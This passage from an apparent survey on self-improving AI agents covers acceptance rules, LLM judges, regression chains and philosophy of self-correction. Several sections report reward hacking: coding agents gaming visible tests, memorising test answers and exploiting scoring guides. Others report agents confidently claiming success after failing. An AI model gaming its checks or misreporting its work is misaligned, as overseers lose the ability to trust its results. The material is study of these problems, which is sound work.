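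About four fifths of the improvement came from being able to reject changes, even when the agent used its own tests to decide. This makes the evidence that an outside check is needed weaker than the paper's title suggests. However, the trial was small and covered only one game, and in the main experiment the agent's own tests did much worse than the hidden check with most models.

The hidden check also made mistakes. In one run it accepted a change that raised the score on that check from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the final evaluation games from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals. The allowance δ can also let small losses accumulate. If δ were 5% of the current score, ten successive losses of 5% would all pass and leave the program with about 60% of its original score.

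### A judge that cannot see the result

A better model could judge the changes instead. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that edited a website to attract as many signups as possible. They measured success by how many simulated users signed up when visiting each version. The agent ran in a separate container with no connection to the simulation, which they verified before every run.

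They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change:

- Self-report: keep the change if the agent says it is an improvement.
- A judge: a stronger language model reads the complete files, the change and its own past verdicts, and decides without seeing the signups.
- An outside check: keep the change only if signups go up.

Each method had three runs of six changes, for a total of 54. The agent called every change an improvement, but 56% failed to increase signups. The self-report method therefore accepted all of its changes. Its signups rose from an average of 33.3 at the start to a peak of 95.0, then fell to 76.7.

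In one of these runs, the agent simplified the signup process and rewrote the page, which raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added a line about satisfied customers, an email box and a testimonial, which are all standard advice for websites. Together, these additions lowered signups to 91. The first changes worked because they fixed obvious faults. Further improvement required information about how these particular users would react.

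The judge was more selective, but it still accepted four of the ten changes that didn't help and rejected three of the eight that did. Its runs ended with an average of 86.7 signups, compared with 113.0 for runs that used the outside check. Park and Choi had instructed it to reject changes by default and warned it that decorative additions could backfire. It could work out how long the page was and what was on it, but not how much each feature mattered to the simulated users.

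The judge's disadvantage disappeared on a second task, where the page had to meet five listed requirements, such as having an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge could check them all by reading the files. It accepted all the changes that increased the number of requirements met and no others. The self-report method still accepted every change, including the half that achieved nothing.

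*EvilGenie* (2025) found something similar when it gave coding agents problems on which they could easily cheat. A language model that read the agents' work was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. In those unambiguous cases, the model could see the evidence in the code.

Park and Choi conclude that what a judge can see matters more than how capable it is. Their two tasks support this, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, since counting words is easier than predicting what people like. Park and Choi also chose the simulated users' preferences, and a judge with general knowledge of marketing might predict real customers better than simulated ones. The outside check had no wrong acceptances because they defined a wrong acceptance by the same signup count that the check used.

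They broadened that definition after registering their plan. The original definition counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that standard none of the three methods made any mistakes on the signup task. Counting harmful changes as well is sensible, but the result would be more convincing if they had planned to do so from the start.

In three more runs, Park and Choi told the agent only whether the outside check had accepted each change, not the number of signups. The average final result was 110.0, almost the same as 113.0. So the check seems to have helped mainly by keeping bad changes out, although three runs can't rule out some benefit from seeing the numbers.

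An outside measure can also count the wrong thing. When the agent removed the email confirmation step, signups rose and the outside check accepted the change. The judge rejected it because it might only produce more unconfirmed accounts. If the website's owner wants real customers, the judge may have been right.

### A fixed test that the agent can practise on

An agent can mislead an evaluator it cannot edit if it can run the same test many times. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how often this happens when language models repeatedly revise a piece of code. Its researchers later included this work in a longer paper, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026).

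In most of the tasks, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one step of a computation on a graphics processor. The agent saw how fast each kernel ran alone. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete program for training a neural network and measured whether training got faster. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster alone but training wasn't, or if the training test failed. They gave 43 such tasks to three language models, for 100 steps each.

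Across all versions of the experiment, 73.8% of the results met this definition. On ten other problems, such as scheduling and packing, where the agent saw its results on only some of the test cases, 46.8% did. On the kernel tasks, the share of apparent successes exceeded the share of real ones by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 after 100. The agent probably found the easy, real improvements first, then found more changes that helped only on the visible test as it kept searching.

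"Reward hacking" may be too harsh a name for some of these cases. If a kernel takes up 1% of training time, making it twice as fast saves only half a percent, which is easy to miss when timing a complete run. The agent would have done what it was asked, but the task wouldn't have been worth much. The distinction matters less for an acceptance rule, because the change doesn't help in either case.

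SpecBench uses larger tasks, from a small parser to an entire operating system. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its hidden tests combine features that the instructions already require. Zhao and colleagues found that every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results, but none eliminated the gap. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although the fit was loose. Some agents memorised test answers, while others built features that worked separately but failed when combined.

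People can leave the same kind of gap. Zhao and colleagues examined a compiler that an AI had written under careful human guidance. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run. The tests for this one contained only valid code, so nobody had checked whether it reported errors in invalid code, and the hidden tests exposed the gap.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found evidence in the other direction. It tested a series of agents, each a rewritten version of an earlier one, on 38 kernel cases that weren't used to choose the rewrites. Later agents hacked the reward less often, though the study couldn't identify which rewrites were responsible. Both findings can be true, because this one concerns later versions of an agent, while the growing gap concerned more steps on the same task.

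### Asking the agent to check itself

Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no outside information. From time to time, they showed the agent its whole history of changes and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the test. If it decided that it was, later instructions included a warning. They varied how often this happened:

| When the agent reviewed its work | Reward hacking, kernels | Reward hacking, other problems |
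|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviews after 15% of steps seemed to help with kernels, but reviews after 10% or 20% didn't. It is hard to see why only the middle rate would work, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Reviewing each new best score gave the best result on kernels and the worst on the other problems.

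These results continue a line of research in which Huang and colleagues found in 2023, as Park and Choi recount, that the language models of the time didn't get better at reasoning tasks by reviewing their own answers without outside feedback, and sometimes got worse. Kumar and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, which can make a model better at reviewing its work without help. But that training rewards correct answers, so the model still gets outside feedback during training.

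More recent work hasn't solved this problem for tasks where the model can't see the result. Park and Choi cite a 2026 study by Advani of agents that confidently reported success when they had failed. Advani tried five judging models with five different instructions, and no combination reliably detected the false reports. A model can often find a mistake in a calculation by redoing it, but it can't tell whether a parcel arrived from its own description of the delivery.

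### Improving the evaluator with a small reference

Outside feedback on every change may take too much time or human work. For example, a person may not be able to carefully judge the thousands of written reports that an agent produces while it improves. Two projects from 2026 therefore let the evaluator improve along with the agent, and use a small set of trusted judgements to keep the evaluator accurate.

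In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build an evaluator from small detectors that each look for one kind of fault. A search tries combinations of detectors and favours those that agree with the known judgements on ten reference items. It also uses agreement on outputs nobody has judged. A second set of trusted judgements, kept out of the search, serves as an audit.

The audit matters because a search through many evaluators can find one that matches the reference items by luck. Suppose there are ten reference items, each either good or bad, and the search tries 1,000 evaluators that guess at random. The chance that a given evaluator gets all ten right is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. Testing on ten more items that were not used in the search would expose almost every lucky guesser.

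Zhang and colleagues used their evaluator to improve an agent's skills in writing code, querying databases and writing reports. For comparison, they ran the same process with the correct answers in place of the evaluator, or with the best available scoring guide where there were no correct answers. The evaluator produced between 88% and 110% of the gains from the comparison runs. If correct answers raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, the evaluator would raise it to between 58.8 and 61.

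When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on the trusted judgements, the evaluator degenerated until it detected nothing useful. Even with a scoring guide, the agent learned to write reports that exploited the guide. A separate judge detected this, and the researchers fixed the problem by adding one detector. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. That is encouraging, but the system relied on two further judges as well as the reference. The exploit also shows that success against a scoring guide is weak evidence of a report's quality.

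The Red Queen Gödel Machine, the Cambridge project mentioned earlier, does this for programs that rewrite their own code. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, start from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and divide it into periods:

1. During a period, one evaluator stays fixed and judges all the agents. For example, one program reviews the papers that other programs write.
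2. Meanwhile, the search creates rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed reference set, such as papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, the evaluator with the best result on the reference takes over. If there is a tie, the old one stays.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the replaced evaluator, and the new one judges agents again as needed.

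The last step addresses the risk that an agent gets credit because its descendants had an easier test. The system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, which is lower for those it has tested less. If one evaluator is right on nine of ten reference cases and another on 80 of 100, their cautious estimates (the fifth percentiles of their likely accuracy) are about 64% and 73%, so the system ranks the second one higher.

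Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the reference set, and suppose that every estimate is within η of it. Then choosing the evaluator with the highest estimate guarantees

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

With η at three percentage points, the new evaluator could be up to six points worse. If the system tests every evaluator on the whole set, η is zero and each replacement is an improvement. In both cases, the guarantee covers only accuracy on the reference.

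The clearest evidence that this can help comes from coding tasks. Iacob and colleagues gave one search a fixed set of tests, and another the same tests plus a code reviewer that improved along with the programmer. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the resulting agents solved 75.0% and 82.1%, respectively, of the tasks held back from the search. On an easier benchmark, the difference was smaller, 69.9% against 71.7%. The search couldn't change the tests used for these scores, so a lenient reviewer couldn't have inflated them.

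For scientific papers and mathematical proofs, the reference contains judgements of existing work but no tests for new work, so Iacob and colleagues used panels of other evaluating programs. With similar amounts of computation, the average acceptance rate for papers rose from 21.8% to 38.8%, and the strictest reviewer's rate rose from 1% to 2%. No human reviewed the papers, and one of the four reviewers on the panel came from the same search.

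The best proof-writing program from the search averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a program that people had designed for such problems. When Iacob and colleagues left out the grader that had developed in the same search, the advantage disappeared, with averages of 4.03 and 4.08. The new grader agreed better with human marks than the older graders did, so its higher marks might be justified.

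A reference set can also miss a fault that appears only in the agent's own work. The search with fixed evaluators produced a reviewer that had learned from decisions on human papers, but it accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. In the Red Queen version, Iacob and colleagues added a reward for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The new reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate, but it agreed with 80% of the reference decisions, fewer than the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search did.

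Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good. If the AI-written ones were worse, the new reviewer would still be too lenient, and if they were better, too strict. To find out, someone would have to judge a sample of the AI-written papers and add those judgements to the reference.

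## How repairing one fault introduces another

An agent can correctly judge that a rule is faulty and still do harm by repairing it. Suppose the courier program finds that its list of stops shows an address twice whenever two parcels are going there. The van only has to stop once, so the program removes the duplicates. But the loading rule sets the number of parcels to put in the van by the number of lines on that list, so the second parcel now stays at the depot. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work.

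### Why a correct diagnosis isn't enough

The duplicates were a real fault, but another rule relied on them. An agent can easily miss this kind of dependence, because the code it repairs may contain no reference to the code that relies on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 was extending a program through a series of requests. At the eighth request, it wrote a set of decorators, which are pieces of code that wrap a function and alter what it does. A later request was to make the decorators stackable, but by then the model could no longer see the conversation in which it had written them. It searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve, saw that the decorators were very recent, and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. It redesigned them, and two tests of the earlier version failed.

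Two errors can also cancel out. Say the courier has a refrigerated van that should keep medicines at 5 degrees. The sensor reads 3 degrees high, and a rule subtracts 3 from every reading, so the medicines stay at 5. If the program finds no reason for the subtraction in the sensor's manual and deletes the rule, a true 5 degrees will look like 8, and the program will cool the van to 2. If a mechanic replaces the sensor instead, a true 5 will look like 2, and the program will let the van warm up to 8. Either repair alone removes a real error but puts the medicines at the wrong temperature.

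An acceptance rule applied to one change at a time should reject both repairs, because each alone lowers true performance. The agent can remove the errors safely only by making both changes together, and even that does not protect the medicines any better than before. The benefit comes later, for example when a new rule uses the sensor reading without the subtraction.

A repair may also cover only the case the agent noticed. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a program that reads timetables. An agent had to make the program run under Python 3, a version of the programming language in which the function `xrange` no longer exists under that name. The human developers had defined the old name once for the whole file, but the agent replaced it only inside the function that the task exercised.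 Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. By the third task, the project had gained new code that used the old name elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The agent had left a gap that the earlier tests couldn't detect, though the comparison is a little unfair to it, because developers wrote the new code for a file in which the old name worked.

### The arithmetic of repair

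Suppose a program has N faults, every fix removes one, and every fix introduces m new faults on average. The first N fixes create mN new faults, the fixes for those create m²N, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected number of fixes is

N + mN + m²N + … = N / (1 − m).

Clearing 100 faults therefore takes an average of 125 fixes if m is 0.2, 200 if m is 0.5, and 1,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1, each fix introduces one new fault on average. The faults may still run out by chance, but the expected number of fixes is infinite. If m is above 1, the expected number of faults grows with every fix.

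Some fixes also fail to remove the fault they target. If this happens with probability f, and each attempt introduces m new faults on average, then each attempt lowers the number of faults by an average of 1 − f − m. The expected number of attempts needed to clear N faults is therefore N / (1 − f − m). With f and m both at 0.1, clearing 100 faults takes 125 attempts on average.

The formula assumes that the agent finds every new fault. If its tests detect only a share d of them, it will stop after about N / (1 − dm) fixes, believing that it has finished. For 100 original faults and m = 0.2, this gives:

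| Share of new faults detected | Fixes before the agent stops | Faults it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 125 | 0 |
| 75% | 118 | 6 |
| 50% | 111 | 11 |
| 0% | 100 | 20 |

Worse tests make repairs look easier. An agent that measured its progress by how quickly it cleared its list of known faults would therefore prefer the last row.

Counting faults also gives each one equal weight. If the courier program corrects ten misspelt street names and in the process disables the limit on how much a van may carry, it has nine fewer faults but is more dangerous.

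### Faulty fixes by human programmers

According to the available figures, f + m is well below 1 for human programmers. In the records of three Java projects (Ant, AspectJ and Rhino), bad fixes, which either failed to remove a fault or created a new one, made up as much as 9% of all bugs. If bad fixes account for 9% of all the faults people had to fix, f + m is about 0.09, and clearing 100 original faults takes about 110 fixes.

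Large operating systems seem to be harder to repair. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for post-release bugs in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes were incorrect and affected users. If each incorrect fix left exactly one fault behind, clearing 100 faults would take 117 to 132 fixes. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which simultaneous processes run, 39% of fixes were incorrect, so clearing 100 faults would take about 164 fixes.

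Yin and colleagues also found that developers who had never worked on the affected files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the code is part of the problem, but to be sure, one would need to know what percentage of correct fixes such developers made.

One bad fix can lead to another. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, collected 1,579 regressions from 57 versions of Linux, along with 2,630 changes that had caused or fixed them. They looked for chains, in which the fix for one regression causes the next. One chain began with a change to how Linux sets up a table that graphics chips use to manage memory:

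1. The change was meant to work around faulty start-up software, but it caused crashes when the system used table entries that didn't exist.
2. A developer restricted the entries to a valid range on two families of chips. On an older chip, Linux then failed to detect the size of the table.
3. Another fix corrected the detection for the older chip, but caused a third regression.
4. A final fix corrected how Linux counted the entries.

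This took 290 days from the first report. Daniel Vetter, the main developer of the graphics driver, said he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

On average, a bug in a chain took about 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated regression. The bad fixes may not be the reason, because a bug that is hard to understand takes longer to fix and is also more likely to get a bad fix, and in 71% of the chains the first bug was the hardest to fix.

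### Coding agents that break their own work

A coding agent that starts each task in a new conversation is like a developer who has never worked on the files. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models under this condition. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects, and each request started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked all the work so far, but the agents never saw the results. The original developers' changes passed these tests at every step, so the requests didn't conflict.

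The models completed 66% to 84% of individual requests, but on average only 51% of chains ended with every test passing. Depending on the model, 23% to 43% of attempts broke at least one test that had passed. In the first attempts, only about 2.5% of requests (1,403 of 55,545) broke something that had worked. But if regressions happened independently at that rate, about 40% of 20-request chains would contain at least one.

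The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta identified 1,251 requests that a model labelled as regressions and in which an earlier test broke. In 1,111 of them, the broken test came from an earlier request in the same chain. The labels are rough, since two models that classified the same failures in an earlier round agreed only 55% of the time. About one failure in six may also be unfair to the agents, because a second model judged that the hidden test conflicted with the request or demanded more than the request stated.

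Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain passed again later. Mistakes also made the next request harder. Cuadron and Gupta ran the same requests on three models, starting from either the developers' correct code or code with an undetected mistake. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher with the mistake, although for one model the difference could be due to chance.

Cuadron and Gupta also measured the side effects of repair. After each failed request, they told the agent that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, but the share with a regression, where something that had worked broke, also rose by 3 to 9 points. In a trial with two models, they deliberately sent the same message about correct work. About 98% of the needless repairs left the work passing, so a single false alarm rarely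 broke anything for these models.

To test whether the agents' code was harder to build on, Pan and colleagues ran 100 shorter series of three tasks each, using five coding systems with two models. They ran the second and third tasks in each series twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own changes. When the earlier tests also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%, a gap of 14.0 points. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points and in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gaps.

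Almost all of the drop in performance came from faults already in the agent's code. In 68% of the later tasks, the code was failing earlier tests before the task began, and only 1.9% of those tasks ended with every test passing. In one of them, the agent had written a function that split a text into lines and lost the line endings, and it copied the mistake when it later needed to do something similar. When its code passed all the earlier tests, the agent succeeded at the next task about as often as when it started from the developers' code (56.6% against 54.3%, a difference that could be chance). In 28% of the inherited failures, however, the agent had produced no valid change on the previous task, so these were unfinished work rather than regressions.

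Regressions are more common when a change affects code that many other parts use. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks on a compiler, mostly adding new features, and many required changes to its shared code. Claude Opus 4.7 broke existing tests in 16% of tasks, down from 27% for Opus 4.6. Depending on the agent, 44% to 65% of failed attempts included a regression. In 19 of the 82 failures by an agent using GPT-5.5, the code passed every test the agent had written and broke only an older one. The agents were told not to run the test suite, so these figures show how often they break things without checking, and an agent that could run the old tests would probably do better.

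### Getting worse without anyone noticing

Changes to the software around a language model can make a coding agent less efficient, though users who complain that an update has made their agent worse usually blame the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) connected 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code to the same model and gave each the same 50 programming problems. The later releases solved no more problems than the earlier ones, to within statistical error, but processed nearly twice as much text and made nearly twice as many tool calls. Releases that consisted largely of fixes tended to do more processing without solving more problems.

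With 50 problems, a difference of several points between two releases could easily be luck, but the rise in processing is clearer. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced several declines to particular changes, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. Those checks confirmed that the code ran correctly, but nobody had tested how well the agent solved problems with it. Human developers made these updates, but an agent that edited the same code and relied on the same checks would have accepted them too.

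A change can also become a fault long after it passes its tests. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks a user's permission before every protected action. To save time, a language model edits the program to remember the answer and check again only when the user's access token changes. The edited program passes every test. Later, the service starts letting people lend their permissions to others. If the lender loses a permission, the borrower should lose it too, but the borrower's token stays the same, so the edited program keeps giving the borrower access. The original program remains correct because it checks every time.

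In an experiment with changes like this, Zhang and colleagues used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine to run 48 searches that kept an archive of earlier versions. The permission rules changed partway through, and the tests changed with them. When the system chose a program by the scores already stored in the archive, it kept an unsafe one in 22 of the 48 searches, even though each of those archives contained a correct version. The unsafe program had earned its high score under the old rules. When the system retested the archived programs and chose by the new results, it picked a correct one every time, at least according to those tests. All 22 failures came from searches with the same language model, so the proportion could be very different with another one.

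An acceptance rule can even keep a known fault in place. The usual rule is to keep the current version if no proposal passes, which is sensible only while the current version works. Zhang and colleagues found 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed replacements failed the safety tests. In all 14, the usual rule correctly rejected the replacements but left the unsafe program running. A rule that returned to the original program restored safety in every case, using the same proposals and test results.

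### What regression tests protect

The most common remedy is to keep the test for every past task and run them all after each change. These regression tests record what earlier versions had to do, which helps an agent that can't remember writing those versions. Pan and colleagues' results support this remedy, since working from their own code didn't measurably handicap the agents when that code passed the earlier tests. Running the tests immediately also lets an agent repair a regression before it builds anything else on the mistake.

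A test can expose a fault or preserve it, depending on what it measures. In the refrigerated van, the new sensor will pass a test that compares it with a good thermometer, but that test will miss the effect on the medicines. A test that measures the temperature of the medicines will reveal the problem. A test that only checks whether the program subtracts 3 will preserve the error, and will fail when someone makes both repairs correctly. An agent that treats every failed test as a regression will reject that good change, so it also needs a way to retire outdated tests.

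### What small changes and rollback protect

Small, separate changes make a regression easier to find and undo. If the courier program made 64 changes last month and a test that used to pass now fails, it can run the test on the version from halfway through and keep halving the remaining range. This finds the change that caused the failure in six tests. If the program had made them all as one large change, it would have to undo everything or search through the code.

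Small changes can still cause regressions. Each of the Linux developers' fixes addressed a narrow problem, yet the chain took 290 days to end. An agent also can't always undo one small change without undoing others. If ten later changes rely on it, removing it may cause another regression, and the success-story algorithm avoids this only by undoing the later changes too. Many small changes may also add clutter. In the Qwen Code releases, larger average changes correlated with less processing, though this doesn't show which caused which.

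Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, can stop a harmful program from running before the agent understands the fault, while it looks for a proper repair. But an earlier version was only correct for the conditions of its time, as the stored scores in the permissions experiment showed. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing a fallback again under current conditions, and pausing the program if no version passes. In their main experiments, the original program stayed correct when the rules changed. But in another test, a rule change made every earlier version incorrect, and the system had to pause until it had a repair that passed.

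The agent must also decide which version to repair. Zhang and colleagues found that editing the original program restored safety more often than editing the failed one, though how much more often depended on the model doing the editing. This fits the case of the agent that copied its own mistake about line endings. Starting again from the original avoids such mistakes but discards any useful changes made since.

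### Behaviour that no test covers

If the old and new versions of a program get the same result on every test, the tests give the agent no reason to reject the new version. The agent also can't use them to find the harmful change among 64 small ones or to decide when to roll back. In the permissions experiment, choosing programs by new test results removed every failure that the main tests could detect. Zhang and colleagues then tried sequences of events that those tests had left out, and 6 of the 48 chosen programs were unsafe, compared with 24 when the system used old scores. The search had no way to find the remaining six.

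An agent can extend its tests. The compiler in TensorBench has tests that generate random inputs and compare the results with those of a trusted program, which covers many cases nobody would think to write down. Where no trusted program exists, the agent can run its old and new versions on the same inputs and list every difference. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, but someone then has to decide which differences are improvements. The courier program could replay last month's deliveries with and without the rule that subtracts 3 before deleting it. If none of those deliveries needed refrigeration, the two versions will give the same results, and the first evidence of the regression may be a pharmacy's complaint that its medicines arrived too cold.

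## Whether self-correction converges in the long run

The pharmacy's complaint at least gives the program a chance to correct its mistake. If every harmful rule eventually caused such a complaint, and the program kept repairing its rules, its errors might disappear in the long run, however bad its early judgements were. Philosophers have defended this idea since the 19th century, and learning theorists have proved some versions of it. But the proofs rely on assumptions that a self-modifying agent may not satisfy.

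### Peirce's thesis and Laudan's objection

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) thought that science deserves trust because it corrects its own errors. A conclusion may be wrong at any stage, he wrote, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error". On this view, the method is justified by the conclusions it reaches in the long run if people keep using it, so nobody has to show that its present conclusions are probably true.

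This works well for some questions. Suppose the courier program estimates that its ring-road rule gets 80% of parcels there on time, but the true figure is a steady 60%. As the program records more deliveries, the observed share will approach 60%, so the program can use the same record to detect the error and correct its estimate.

Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, objects that most scientific questions aren't like this. Finding out that a theory is false doesn't provide a better one. The courier's record may show that the ring road isn't the fastest way to the harbour, but it won't show that the ferry is faster. If the program has a list of 20 routes that includes the best one, it can find the best by ruling out the other 19. If the list is endless or leaves out the best route, the program can reject bad routes forever without getting any closer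 to the best one.

Laudan distinguishes a strong thesis from a weaker one. The strong thesis is that science replaces its errors with something better. The weaker thesis is that science can tell whether a proposed alternative is closer to the truth than the refuted theory. A good acceptance rule gives an agent something like the ability that the weaker thesis describes. But the agent still needs a source of good proposals, and correcting errors doesn't guarantee one.

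*Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (Mayo, 2017) defends Peirce's thesis by reading it as a claim about tests. On Mayo's account, a hypothesis has good evidence only if it has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed the error if the hypothesis were false. *(Part 2) Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (Mayo, 2013) distinguishes this from the idea that estimates improve as the sample grows towards infinity. If a useless change passes a test by luck, repeating the test will reveal it, because a change that passes 5% of the time should pass about one of the next 20 tests, while one that passes 80% of the time should pass about 16.

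Peirce had a low opinion of simply waiting for errors to show up. He called accepting a claim because nothing has refuted it yet "crude induction". Mayo remarks that such a belief may get corrected, "but with a bang". The courier's belief that it could safely delete the rule for the refrigerated van was an example of crude induction.

She argues that self-correction depends on the quality of the tests, since repetition can't expose an error that every trial shares. Even a severe test can only be used on proposals that someone has made.

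### Reichenbach's vindication

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, made a more modest case for induction in the 1930s. He accepted Hume's argument that nobody can show, without circularity, that the future will resemble the past, but he argued that a method can be worth using even if nobody knows it will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts his comparison of induction to an operation on a sick man. The doctor doesn't know whether the operation will save the man, but knows that nothing else could. Philosophers call this kind of justification a vindication.

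Reichenbach's aim was to find a limiting frequency. Let fₙ be the share of the first n parcels that arrived on time. The limiting frequency is p if, for any margin δ, however small, there is a number N such that fₙ stays within δ of p for every n above N. The *straight rule* estimates p by the observed share fₙ. Reichenbach argued as follows:

1. Either the sequence has a limiting frequency or it doesn't.
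2. If it does, the straight rule will eventually come within any chosen margin of it and stay there.
3. If it doesn't, no rule can find it.
4. So the straight rule succeeds if any rule can.

The second step follows directly from the definition of a limit. The third is also true, but it is less important than it looks, because a sequence without a limiting frequency can still be perfectly predictable. Suppose parcels arrive in blocks that double in length, with one late, two on time, four late, eight on time and so on. The share that arrive on time will swing between about one third and two thirds forever, so it has no limit, but a program that detected the pattern could predict every delivery.

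The comparison with the operation also assumes that little is lost by trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marc Lange's objection that whether to try may depend on the penalty for being wrong. A courier that could lose its licence after ten more late parcels might do better to stop experimenting.

### Infinitely many rules and no date

Infinitely many other rules have the same property as the straight rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives an example with a coin that lands heads, heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, tails. A rival rule adds a correction to the observed share of heads. After the first flip, the straight rule's estimate for heads is 100% and the rival's is 0%. After eight flips, the estimates are 37.5% and 40.6%. The correction shrinks to zero as the flips continue, so the two estimates have the same limit.

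A rule that gives the answer "100%" for the first million deliveries and then follows the straight rule would also find the limit. So Reichenbach's argument supports rules that give any answer at all about tomorrow. He preferred the straight rule because it is easier to use, but that doesn't show it is more accurate. Franz Huber replies that deductive logic also has many equivalent systems of rules, and nobody demands a reason for choosing one. But equivalent systems of logic allow the same conclusions, while these rules give different answers about the next delivery.

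Formal learning theory narrows the choice by adding other aims, such as changing conclusions as seldom as possible. Suppose every parcel that left before eight has arrived on time. A program that predicts this will continue, and drops that prediction at the first late parcel, changes its conclusion at most once. A program that predicts the pattern will break at the hundredth parcel may have to change its conclusion when that parcel arrives on time, and again when a later one is late. That is a reason to prefer the first program, though its present conclusion may still be far from the truth.

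Reichenbach's argument also doesn't establish how large the number N is, only that it exists, which is why critics like to quote the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead". Even if 80% of the first million parcels arrived on time, the limiting frequency could be 30%, because any finite beginning is compatible with any limit.

A rule that works for 50 years and then fails would suit most courier firms, so it seems wrong to reply that a method that can't succeed in the long run won't succeed in the short run either.

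Statisticians can say how many observations are enough if they assume more. If deliveries are independent and all have the same chance of success, there is at least a 95% probability that the observed share of successes after 10,000 deliveries is within 1.4 percentage points of the true chance of success. Flanagan and Martin (2012), in *Science and the Modest Image of Epistemology*, describe how people improved the straight rule by adding conditions of this sort, such as a large and representative sample. But these conditions are claims about the world, and they can become false, for example if a bridge closes and changes the chance that a delivery succeeds.

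Even if we knew the date by which the straight rule would converge, it would guarantee only an accurate estimate of how often a program's rule fails, and that estimate doesn't by itself make the program more punctual.

### Why no program can learn every pattern

Perhaps a cleverer method could learn every pattern that a computer can produce. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable method can. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to work out a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof. Take any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each possible next digit. Then build a sequence like this:

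1. Run the program on the digits so far.
2. If it gives the digit 1 a probability above 50%, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Go back to the first step.

A computer can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But the program never gives the correct next digit a probability above 50%, so it never learns the pattern. The dispatcher who made every forecast fail used the same method, but he had to react to each forecast. Here, anyone who has the program's code can write out the sequence in advance to any length.

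A slightly longer program could predict this sequence perfectly by running the first program and predicting the opposite of its output. We could combine the two into a better predictor, but there would be another sequence that the combination never learns to predict.

A predictor that averages over all computable predictors can eventually learn every computable sequence, but by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) examines whether an approach developed by Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin avoids the problem. Their predictor includes programs that may never finish. A computer can approximate each of its forecasts more and more closely, but has no general way to tell when an approximation is close enough. An agent that acts on a forecast has to stop approximating at some point. Sterkenburg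 points out that if a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies again.

The courier may never meet the sequence that defeats its program. But a computable agent cannot have a guarantee that covers every computable world, so it has to settle for one that covers less.

### Staying close to the best of ten forecasters

An agent can instead aim to do almost as well as the best method in a given set, whatever happens. As in Reichenbach's argument, success is guaranteed only if one of the methods succeeds, but here the guarantee can also include a numerical limit on how far the agent falls behind the best method.

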